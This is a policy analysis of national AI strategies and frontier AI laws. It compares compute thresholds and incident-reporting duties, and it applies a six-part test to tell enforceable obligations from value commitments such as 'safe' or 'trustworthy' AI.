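# Which value commitments in national AI strategies carry enforceable obligations

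## National AI strategies, AI laws and the developers they address

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out what a country wants from artificial intelligence, how the government plans to achieve it, and which principles should guide the work. Most strategies contain plans for research money, skills and computing capacity, and some pages on safe or ethical use. A strategy usually has no legal force, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. Far fewer governments have passed laws that bind the companies developing AI.

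Canada published what most observers count as the first national strategy in 2017, and China and Finland followed within the year. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, count 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025, with another 30 strategies in preparation. The European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries also have regional strategies. The strategies of 2017 to 2019 came from a small group of technologically advanced states and dealt mainly with research funding, talent and broad ethical commitments, which nearly all later strategies repeat. Governments are now on their second round of strategies, which cover computing power, control over national data, and safety more fully.

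South Korea's current plan is a fair example. In February 2026, the country's Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy published *대한민국 인공지능행동계획*, the "Republic of Korea AI Action Plan", for 2026 to 2028. It aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers and sets out twelve fields of work, including an "AI highway" of infrastructure, domestic models, defence, culture and regulatory reform. None of the twelve headings is an instruction to a company. The plan does have a basis in the country's AI law, whose table of contents, as translated by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), lists an article on drawing up AI master plans and another on the council. But providing for a plan in law does not turn the plan's aims into duties for anyone else.

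### Which documents a court or regulator can enforce

What separates a strategy from a law is who has to obey it, and who can act when somebody does not.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It can impose duties on private companies, give an authority the power to check compliance, and set fines, and courts will enforce it. In most countries, a regulation is a more detailed rule that a minister or agency writes under powers granted by a statute, and it binds in the same way. The EU's AI Act is also formally a "regulation", but in the EU that means a law that applies directly in every member state. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, which covers the drafts of September 2025, describes four levels of rules in South Korea: the act, a decree that puts the statutory duties into operation, ministry notices on what to document and when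 to file, and guidelines with checklists and forms. The guidelines are not binding, though the ministry means them to shape how companies comply.

A statute is not always enforceable in practice. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that a legislature can create a duty and leave its operation to later rules. It can also omit the penalty. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no fines, so officials applying it to private companies have to rely on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure.

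An executive order is a binding instruction from the American president to federal agencies. It reaches private companies only through powers that the constitution or a statute already supplies, and it lasts until a president withdraws it. In January 2025, Donald Trump withdrew Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's order on AI safety and security. A new order then directed officials to write a plan for American leadership in AI, and the White House published the AI Action Plan, which contains more than 90 actions, that July. The plan is the American national AI strategy. Because the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, most of its binding rules on AI come from the states or from powers that federal agencies hold under older laws.

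Standards and pledges are weaker still. A standard describes an agreed way of doing something, such as assessing the risks of a system. The best-known American example, the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary, and a company that ignores it doesn't have to explain why unless a law or contract refers to it. A pledge is a public promise, such as those AI companies made around the Seoul summit in 2024. Lawyers group standards, pledges, principles and guidance together as soft law. Soft law is often more specific than binding law. Prabhakar and colleagues note that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than legislation does and still carry no penalty.

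Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks). The code offers them a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is legally binding.

Pledges can also lead to laws. By 2025 the major developers were publishing safety frameworks, which are written accounts of how they assess and manage severe risks from their models. In the opening findings of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), reproduced in the AGORA database, California's legislators acknowledged this practice but added that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public, and they made reporting mandatory.

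### The laws that followed

Many governments have an AI strategy but no AI law. Australia proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024, consulted on them, and in December 2025 chose a National AI Plan instead, according to the AI Policy Observatory's *all country summaries*. Colombia has had a strategy since 2019 and Brazil since 2021, but in mid-2025 their AI bills were still before their legislatures. The United Kingdom relies on its existing sector regulators, and Singapore relies largely on guidance.

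These are the main binding instruments, in the order in which they took or will take effect:

- China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, a set of ministerial rules below the level of a statute, have applied to services offered to the Chinese public since 15 August 2023.
- The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, though the EU has since postponed several duties for high-risk systems.
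- Japan's AI Promotion Act, the statute without private-sector penalties, dates from 2025.
- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026.
- South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect together with its enforcement decree on 22 January 2026, as the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* confirms.
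- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which the state then rewrote to match California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).
- Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) covered the signing), takes effect on the same day as New York's, with its framework and audit duties starting a year later.

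Korean officials presented their act as the first in the world to impose legal safety obligations on frontier AI, Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* on the day the act took effect. The claim is true of countries, but the EU's rules for the most capable models had applied since the previous August, and California's law had taken effect three weeks earlier.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

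A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Lawmakers need a test that a company can apply to itself, preferably before the model exists, but capability is hard to measure in advance. So they count the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, which it released in December 2024. If each chip sustained about 3 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for that hardware, the run took about 3 × 10^24 operations. A run of 10^26 operations, the figure in the American state laws, would take 100,000 of the same chips five to six weeks.

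| Law | Training compute | Annual revenue | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | No test | The developer can contest the classification; the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Above $500 million for the heavier duties | None |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Above $500 million for the heavier duties | The model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state |
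| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Above $500 million for the heavier duties | None in the definition |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | No test for the safety duties | The system is state of the art and could have wide and significant impact |

The figures are similar, but their legal effects differ. In the EU, under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which makes it a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the act's category for models that carry extra duties. A developer can rebut this presumption by showing that the model's actual capabilities pose no such risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities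 or impact are equivalent, whatever its training compute.

California defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started a training run intended to reach that figure, and the definition includes no presumption that a developer could rebut. A company can therefore come under the law well before it releases anything. The count includes the original run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is also a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. A smaller company above the compute threshold has lighter duties, including publishing a short transparency report with each new model.

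New York and Illinois copied these definitions almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds a clause covering any developer whose model operates in New York, wherever the developer is based, and exempts accredited universities in the state for their academic research. The Illinois bill, in the version published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, which must publish a list of those that have filed.

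South Korea also starts from 10^26 operations, but Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* lists two further conditions that a system must meet: it must use state-of-the-art technology and have the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. The duties fall on the company that trained the model, unless someone downstream changes it substantially, for instance by fine-tuning it in a way that alters its risks. The act's revenue figures determine whether a foreign company without a Korean address must appoint a representative in the country, not whether these duties apply.

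No complete public list exists of the companies these laws cover, partly because developers often don't disclose their training compute and outsiders have to estimate it. The EU's law has the broadest coverage. Several flagship systems had already crossed its threshold of 10^25 operations by February 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025). In Illinois, the law firm Shumaker expects only a handful of the largest developers to qualify today (*Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*). Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* names OpenAI, Meta and Google, and Anthropic almost certainly qualifies too. California and New York use the same thresholds, so their laws should cover much the same companies. In September 2025 the South Korean government said that no model anywhere yet met its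 compute standard but that it expected some to do so soon, The Asia Business Daily reported. The leading American models have very probably met it since.

Chinese developers are harder to classify. Independent assessments cited by Prabhakar and colleagues put the best Chinese systems only three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models in mid-2026. Yet by the arithmetic above, DeepSeek trained V3 with about a third of the compute that would meet the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of what would meet California's. It then trained V3 further to build R1, a strong reasoning model. A developer that nears the frontier with little compute can therefore stay outside every law in the table except the EU's, which would cover it only if the Commission decided to include it.

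California's legislators wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. They told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The Commission must amend the EU act's threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary.

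Laws written for frontier AI currently apply to a small group of very large companies. Meanwhile, 95 governments have published AI strategies, most of which promise safe or ethical AI. What does any developer have to do differently when a government makes that promise?

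## How to tell an enforceable duty from a statement of values

A statement in a national AI strategy that AI should be safe, fair or transparent is a value commitment, which does not by itself change what a developer must do. It matters legally once a binding instrument turns it into an operational obligation. Such an obligation specifies who must do what and when, can be checked by an authority, and carries a consequence for failing to perform it.

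Six questions separate the two:

1. Addressee: who must act?
2. Required act: what must they do, or stop doing?
3. Trigger: what event or condition brings the duty into play?
4. Deadline or proof: by when must they act, or what evidence must they produce?
5. Authority: which public body can check, and with what powers?
6. Consequence: what can happen to an addressee that does not comply?

The incident rule in California's SB 53 is an enforceable duty because it specifies who must act, what they must do and by when, and who can penalize them for failing to. A frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer that doesn't.

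The duty becomes harder to enforce if any one of these parts is missing. If the law said only that "incidents must be reported", the developer, the cloud company hosting the model and the customer using it could each assume that somebody else would do it. If it told developers to "respond responsibly", a developer could claim to have complied whether it shut the model down or only wrote an internal memo. Without a trigger, a company could argue that its near miss was not the kind of event the legislature had in mind. Without a deadline, nobody could tell whether a company had failed to report or was still going to. If no authority received the reports, no official would notice that one was missing, and without a penalty, an official who did notice could do little more than ask the company to comply.

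### Where the test comes from

Most of the six parts come from Crawford and Ostrom's *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), which breaks a rule into five components: the attribute (who), the deontic (may, must or must not), the aim (the action or outcome), the condition (when and where) and the "or else" (the punishment). "A driver must stop at a red light or get a ticket" is a rule because it has all five. Without the ticket it would be a norm, and without the "must" as well it would be what Crawford and Ostrom call a strategy, meaning a shared way of doing things, not a national strategy.

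By this standard, ordinary legislation contains few rules. *A Systematic Approach to Institutional Analysis* (Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues, 2010) applied the grammar to part of a federal transportation law and to a Georgia law on abortion. It found 245 statements, of which 238 were norms and only four had a sanction. It counted only explicit sanctions, so it left out the federal funding that a regional planning body could lose by ignoring the transportation law. All four sanctions concerned reports that doctors had to file. Two were $500 fines for filing late, and two allowed a court to order the filing and punish a doctor who still refused. Late filing is easy to prove, which probably helps explain why legislators also include reporting duties in AI laws.

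The same exercise showed how hard it can be to tell whom a law binds. On a sample of the transportation law, two coders agreed 70% of the time on the attribute (who the rule applies to) and only 45% of the time on the condition (when, where or how it applies). One reason was that passive sentences let the drafter leave out the person who has to act.

An "or else" needs more than a threat in the text. *People Don't Talk in Institutional Statements* (Watkins and Westphal, 2015) follows Ostrom in requiring that another rule or norm back the sanction and that somebody have the job of watching for violations. *IG Parser* (2025), which describes software for coding laws in the current version of the grammar, treats the "or else" as a second, linked statement with its own who, what and when. In California's case, the second statement is that the attorney general may sue. The word "may" means the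 attorney general has no duty to go to court, even if a developer fails in its duty to report. The six-part test therefore has separate questions for the authority and the consequence.

The test has to cover a provision together with its cross-references, because the parts of a duty can be far apart. EU legislation often spreads them over several sentences, according to *Computational Identification of Regulatory Statements in EU Legislation* (2025), and the AI Act is a good example. Under Article 8, high-risk AI systems "shall comply" with a set of requirements, but an AI system can't be fined. Article 16 places the duty on the company that provides the system, and Article 99 sets out the fine. Someone who read only Article 8 would conclude that it binds nobody. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) explains that the act generally uses "shall" for obligations, "shall not"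 for prohibitions and "may" for permissions. Counting every "shall" would still overestimate the number of duties, partly because some only establish a body or a legal status.

Political scientists and lawyers who study treaties have a coarser scheme. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, describe agreements along three dimensions:

- Obligation means that a rule legally binds the parties.
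- Precision means that the rule defines unambiguously what conduct it requires, allows or forbids.
- Delegation means that third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and possibly make further rules.

How binding a commitment is, how precise it is, and how much authority it gives third parties are all matters of degree, and each can vary without the others. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but gives almost no authority to any third party. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is moderately precise, yet the states that signed it made clear that it did not bind them. The least precise provisions are so general that nobody can tell whether a party has complied. Examples include the promise to "provide for high labor standards" in a side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement,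 and the statement that "AI should be trustworthy."

Vague wording does less harm when someone has the authority to settle what it means. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and leaves the courts to decide what that covers, which they have done for more than a century. Abbott and colleagues argue that where institutions are weak, the parties a vague norm is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves. A developer reading a national strategy is likewise left to interpret its vague commitments.

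A precise rule can still be lenient. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles an hour and understand "drive slowly" to mean ten miles an hour below their usual speed. The vague instruction slows them to 40, while a precise limit of 55 has no effect. Likewise, a duty can pass all six parts of the test and still require very little of a developer.

The six-part test departs from the treaty scheme in one respect, by including coercive enforcement. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left it out of their definition because almost no international institution has it. National governments do, so it is reasonable to ask whether they have used it.

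### Three provisions side by side

The United Kingdom's 2023 AI White Paper, which sets out the regulatory side of its national approach, contains five principles without statutory force. Under the safety principle, AI systems should work securely, safely and robustly throughout their life cycle, with continual attention to their risks. Article 7 of Japan's AI Promotion Act requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with measures that national and local governments take under the act, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. The table compares both with the California rule.

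| Part | UK safety principle | Japan, Article 7 | California incident rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | No: the subject is "AI systems" | Yes: businesses that use AI | Yes: frontier developers |
| Required act | Partly: manage risks, to no stated standard | Partly: cooperate, in ways that depend on later measures | Yes: report the incident |
| Trigger | No: it applies at all times | Partly: a government measure | Yes: discovery of a critical safety incident |
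| Deadline or proof | No | No | Yes: 15 days |
| Authority | Partly: existing regulators, within their existing powers | Partly: the government can request information and investigate | Yes: the Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the attorney general enforces |
| Consequence | No | No fine or criminal penalty; officials can give guidance and publicise cases | Yes for large developers; the act has no penalty for smaller ones |

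The Japanese clause is the hardest to classify. It is part of a statute, and in the official outline on the government website Japanese Law Translation, businesses "shall cooperate". That is firmer than Article 6, under which research institutes need only "endeavor to cooperate" in the site's translation. But the clause does not define cooperation. If a developer refused a ministry's request for its test results, officials could investigate and publicise the matter, but they could not fine the developer under the act. The clause therefore binds businesses in law but falls short of an operational obligation.

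California's rule has weak points too. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty applies only to large developers. The emergency office can easily see when a report arrived, but it may never learn of an incident that nobody reported.

### Scoring whole countries

Adding up the entries in the table would be a mistake, because five clear answers with no consequence are worth much less than the sum suggests. But governments and researchers want to compare whole countries, which requires some kind of score. The evaluation framework that Prabhakar and colleagues published in August 2026 is the most developed attempt at one.

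Evaluators first fix a cut-off date and list the official documents that count as the country's "portfolio", such as statutes, strategies, guidance and budgets. They then score the portfolio on many narrow questions, grouped under 25 criteria and five categories. The scale has five steps: absent, vague, partial, clear and fully specified. Evaluators must cite the provision behind each score and choose the highest step whose whole description fits. If the search can't establish whether a provision exists, they mark the item "not scorable" and leave it out of the average instead of giving it a 1 (absent). This matters for countries that publish little or whose rules lack a reliable translation, because a rule may exist even if the search doesn't find it.

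Prabhakar and colleagues score a document's legal force from 1 to 5, separately from how clear or detailed it is. Strategies and white papers get a 1, voluntary guidelines a 2, and rules that bind only through government purchasing or in a narrow sector a 3. Binding regulations and executive orders get a 4, and a broad statute with strong penalties gets a 5. Looking only at main AI documents, the researchers give the EU and South Korea a 5 and Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework a 2, although they consider Singapore's guidance detailed.

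The scores are a limited guide to enforceable duties for two reasons. First, legal force carries little weight. It is one of four questions under enforceability, which is one of six criteria in a category worth 20% of the total, so it accounts for about 0.8% of a country's overall score. Replacing every strategy with a strict statute would add only 0.03 points to the overall score through this question. Readers interested in enforceable duties therefore need the individual answers rather than the total. Second, the scale for legal force combines the type of document with its penalties. Japan's act is a statute, as a 5 requires, but it lacks the penalties that a 5 also requires and arguably the "established legal consequences" needed for a 4. A low score would not show whether a country lacked a statute or penalties.

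Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure whether a regulator enforces a law, whether companies comply or whether anyone is safer as a result, and that they haven't yet applied the full set of questions to complete national portfolios. They also say that scoring documents can overrate a carefully drafted law that is weakly enforced and underrate soft law that strongly shapes conduct.

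### Soft law that binds indirectly

That concession is also the main objection to the six-part test. Governments often choose soft law deliberately. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argues that states, firms and activists often prefer it to precise, binding commitments. A principle without a penalty can still cost a company money through government contracts, negligence claims, insurance or a later statute.

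Later statutes are the best-documented route from principles to enforceable duties. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which compares AI rules in five jurisdictions, traces the EU's AI Act back to ethics guidelines of 2019, China's generative AI measures of 2023 to ethical norms of 2021, and President Biden's executive order of 2023 to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights of 2022. The comparison is good evidence that principles often supply the content of later law, but poor evidence of how often they become law, because it includes only places that already had binding rules or a bill under discussion. Since then, Canada's bill has stalled, the American order has been revoked, and Australia has dropped its proposed guardrails.

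Contracts can make a principle binding faster. Abbott and colleagues point out that the World Bank's policies on environmental assessment and indigenous peoples become legally binding when the bank writes them into a loan agreement, and that an inspection panel then supervises compliance, often after private complaints. A government buying AI can likewise make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into a contract that names the vendor, sets the dates, and lets the agency inspect the work and stop paying. But the duty covers only that vendor and that contract, and a developer that dislikes the terms can turn down the sale.

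Negligence law and insurance enforce standards less directly. In a negligence case, a court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard can be evidence of what a careful company would have done. But a claim usually has to wait until somebody has been hurt, a serious drawback for the catastrophic risks that frontier laws are meant to prevent. An insurer can act earlier by making compliance with a standard a condition of the policy. However, a private company then checks compliance, and a developer rich enough to cover its own losses may not need the insurance.

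When a non-binding text is paired with a binding instrument, the test applies to the binding one. The non-binding text describes the required act, while the contract, statute or general law of negligence determines who must perform it, how compliance is checked and what happens after a breach. A vendor that has agreed in a contract to follow the American AI Risk Management Framework therefore has an enforceable duty to do so. For signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, the duties and the fines are in the AI Act.

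The test misses some influence, because people also follow norms that no legal instrument backs. Watkins and Westphal interviewed 76 people in ten groups restoring oak woodland around Chicago and found that norms were common and strongly guided what members did. But colleagues in such groups know one another, and pride or shame can deter them as a fine would. Frontier developers are rivals with a lot of money at stake, and their voluntary reporting was too uneven to satisfy California's legislators. The test will probably still miss some real restraint among them. Mistaking soft law for binding law seems the worse error. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* warns that people who do so may trust AI products because of protections that do not exist.

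## What national AI strategies require, and of whom

Governments make most of their promises about AI in national strategies. These promises are very similar across countries, and very few require developers to do anything.

### What 74 strategies contain

Faveri and Bhasin have made the fullest count of what strategies contain. They searched for a strategy in each of 205 states, including some outside the United Nations. They considered only documents that dealt solely with AI and covered the whole country, which excluded general digital strategies and plans for a single sector such as defence. They counted updated strategies as separate documents. After dropping strategies that were not publicly accessible or not in English, they had 74 national strategies, plus the three regional ones.

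The researchers read every strategy twice, first to list recurring elements and then to check each document against the list. The elements were goals (what the government wants), approaches (how it plans to get there) and principles (the values that should guide the work). They copied the passage supporting each element into a spreadsheet. Spain's 2024 strategy, for instance, counted as supporting research because it mentions public-private collaboration, new university degrees and training grants. They then reduced each entry to a 1 for present or a 0 for absent.

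| Element | Kind | Strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | Approach | 71 |
| Ethical AI use | Principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity | Goal | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | Goal | 59 |
| Respect for human dignity | Principle | Fewer than 35 |
| Legislative and regulatory efforts | Approach | Fewer than 30 |
| Public consultation | Approach | Fewer than 30 |
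| Human rights | Goal | 23 |
| National security | Goal | 15 |

Of the 68 strategies that endorse ethical AI, at most 29 focus on legislation or regulation, so at least 39 do not. Some of those 39 may still favour rules of some kind, because the researchers used separate codes for standards and certification and for regulation as a principle. The human rights figure counts strategies that make human rights a goal and excludes those that treat them only as a principle, which fall under a different code.

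The study's main limit is that a 1 records only presence, so a sentence in a minister's foreword scores the same as a chapter with a budget and a responsible agency. The scores for the 68 strategies therefore show how widely governments have adopted the vocabulary of ethical AI, but not how many have asked anyone to act on it. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments use ethical language without substantive commitments. They also report no check on whether a second reader would have coded the documents the same way.

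The study also excluded strategies that were not in English. It reports 11 such exclusions, but its appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as written in other languages. Six of the 20 are in Spanish, from Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay, so the results provide little evidence about Spanish-speaking Latin America. Excluding non-English strategies could bias the human rights count downwards, but even if all 20 had made human rights a goal, the total would be 43 out of 94, still less than half.

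The evidence on change over time is weaker. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that strategies have grown more alike since 2020, but they base this on raw yearly totals, and their sample has 18 strategies from 2019 and only three from 2017. Their regional comparison is more informative. African national strategies follow the African Union's strategy more closely than European ones follow the EU's, even though the African Union's strategy is a shared template rather than a mandate, so value language evidently spreads well without enforcement. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little AI expertise of their own borrow heavily from the African Union's document.

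### Human rights without specific steps

An earlier review, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger, 2021), examined what governments meant to do about the values they listed. It covered the strategies that more than 30 states had adopted before March 2021, along with two regional ones. Most mentioned human rights explicitly, usually in passing. That is compatible with the later figure of 23 out of 74, since a passing mention does not make human rights a goal. The three Latin American strategies of the time, from Argentina, Colombia and Uruguay, stressed human rights throughout. The later study's appendix lists all three as Spanish-language documents.

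Almost all the strategies called for reducing the harms of AI, but few explained how, even though they were often quite detailed about research investment and training. Bradley and colleagues also listed which rights each strategy mentioned. Fifteen countries mentioned privacy, and 13 countries and the EU mentioned equality or non-discrimination. Only Australia, Denmark, Malta and the Netherlands dealt with the right to an effective remedy, and for Australia and Malta the reviewers had to look in a separate ethics document. Of these rights, the right to a remedy is the closest to the "consequence" in the six-part test, and it was among the least mentioned.

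Denmark's strategy was the most specific. It set out six ethical principles and promised a data ethics council, clearer legal responsibility for AI and work on the ethical use of data in business, but these were all tasks for the Danish government. Russia's strategy used stronger wording, describing observance of its principles, including human rights, as "obligatory" while the strategy was being carried out. The passage doesn't identify who has to observe them or what happens to anyone who doesn't.

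A later paper, *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025), matched goals to policy instruments and also found that ethical aims often lacked a corresponding regulatory framework. This is weaker evidence because the paper gives its sample size only as "15-20" strategies.

Governments write so much about values without turning them into instructions partly because national AI strategies are meant to persuade. Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, studied 22 European strategies, interviewed three people and sat in on three drafting committees over six months. They found that drafters chose value language deliberately, with both the public and officials in mind, and created urgency by combining fear of falling behind with hope of leading. The study did not measure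 whether this language moved readers. Still, deadlines and penalties tend to reduce support, so drafters trying to win it have little reason to include them.

### Who has to act in six strategies

Finding out who has to do what requires reading the documents one at a time, because counting elements across 74 of them doesn't show it. For each of six governments, the table lists the main strategy or plan, a phrase about values from it, and the people it directs.

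| Document | Value phrase | Who is expected to act |
|---|---|---|
| United States, AI Action Plan (July 2025) | "objective and free from top-down ideological bias" | Federal agencies |
| United Kingdom, AI Opportunities Action Plan (January 2025) | "safe and trusted AI" | Departments and regulators |
| China, New Generation AI Development Plan (2017) | "safe, reliable and controllable" (translated) | Ministries and local governments |
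| India, AI Governance Guidelines (November 2025) | "Trust is the Foundation" | Ministries and new advisory bodies; companies voluntarily |
| Singapore, National AI Strategy 2.0 (December 2023) | "AI for the Public Good" | Government agencies |
| Brazil, AI Plan (July 2024) | "AI for the good of all" (translated) | Ministries and public funders |

The American plan is the most precise of the six about who should act. Many of the actions in its full text, available in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), begin with a lead agency, such as the Commerce Department or the Office of Management and Budget (the White House office that oversees federal spending and management). But they are only "recommended policy actions". Few have a deadline, and none has a penalty. The law firm Latham & Watkins concluded that the plan requires nothing of agencies or companies, whereas three executive orders the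 president signed alongside it do bind agencies.

Frontier developers appear in the plan mostly as partners. The plan's main safety measure is for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks such as cyberattacks and help with making weapons. The center is to do this "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and the plan has no provision for a developer that declines. Under another action, the Pentagon's research agency would launch a programme to fund research on how models work internally and how to control them, but developers would not be required to use the results.

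Only three of the plan's actions open with "require" or "mandate", and all three apply to the government itself or to recipients of federal funding. One would require federal agencies to give staff access to AI tools. Another would require federally funded researchers to disclose certain datasets. The third would require institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and would enforce this rather than rely on voluntary promises.

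Some other actions would reduce existing duties. The plan calls for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under the previous administration, and of its final orders and settlements, to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". A strategy that does not legally bind companies can still direct officials to relax rules that do.

The British plan requires regulators to publish each year how they have enabled AI-driven growth and innovation in their sectors. Developers have no matching duty to report on safety. India's guidelines set out seven principles and rely on voluntary commitments and existing law instead of a new AI statute. They continue a pattern in India's earlier strategy, which Bradley and colleagues found was specific about privacy risks but made no commitments on algorithmic bias, even though it acknowledged the problem.

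Singapore's and Brazil's firmest commitments are about money and people. Prabhakar and colleagues report that Singapore has budgeted S$1 billion for AI over five years and aims to have 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028. According to the AI Policy Observatory, Brazil planned to spend R$23 billion over four years, with particular attention to the public sector. Anyone can later check whether a government spent the money, but there is no comparable way to measure "AI for the good of all."

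The test is most likely to underrate China's strategy. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the 2017 plan to ministries and provincial governments, whose officials have strong career reasons to meet targets set by their superiors. Companies that depend on those officials for permits, funding or contracts also have reason to pay attention. Still, the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" doesn't specify a test or deadline for developers, and those details were only added in later rules.

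As expected, all six strategies direct ministries and budgets rather than developers, though developers may well benefit from the money or lobby over the plans.

### How a strategy can acquire legal force

A strategy can still lead to duties for developers if the government carries it out through a statute, an agency rule, a funding condition or a government contract.

The EU provides the clearest example of a strategy that led to a statute. One of the three main aims of the European Commission's 2018 strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, was to ensure "an appropriate ethical and legal framework", as Bucher and colleagues recount. The AI Act entered into force six years later. Colombia has tried to do the same. According to the AI Policy Observatory, the country's second national policy prepared for an AI law, and in May 2025 two ministries sent Congress a bill with risk categories,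 individual rights and rules on liability.

A law that follows a strategy doesn't necessarily come from it. Brazilian legislators introduced their first AI bills before the government published its 2021 strategy, and the main bill now in Congress came from a commission of jurists that the Senate's president appointed. Australia's strategy, the National AI Plan, replaced a proposed law, though it relies partly on enforceable industry codes under the Online Safety Act 2021.

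China used government agencies to turn its strategy into binding rules. The 2017 plan set 2025 as the date for an initial body of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms. In 2023 seven government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Interim Measures on generative AI. The agencies drew their powers and the penalties largely from existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, rather than from the plan.

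Funding conditions have so far worked against duties on developers, at least in the United States. The Action Plan recommended that agencies that fund AI consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where state rules might make it less effective. In December 2025 an executive order directed the Commerce Department to make states with AI laws the department considers onerous ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. Both measures discourage state governments from regulating AI companies. The plan's proposal on synthetic DNA shows that funding conditions could also add safety duties, but those would apply to laboratories rather than model developers.

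### From a value phrase to a contract clause

American value commitments have come closest to binding developers through government procurement. The Action Plan recommended that the government buy frontier language models only from developers who keep them free of ideological bias. The day the plan was published, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which turned this recommendation into two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be nonpartisan and bars its developer from deliberately building political judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

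The order left the contract terms to the Office of Management and Budget. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to include both principles in every new solicitation or order for a language model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and they had to give their staff a way to report answers that broke the principles. They must ask each vendor for four things:

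- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the developer trained and tested the product
- guidance for users
- a channel for complaints about biased or untruthful answers

An agency that wants more assurance can ask for bias test results, the model's standing instructions, or details of any changes made to comply with another government's rules, such as those of the EU or an American state. Vought also told agencies to make the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, which supports ending the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

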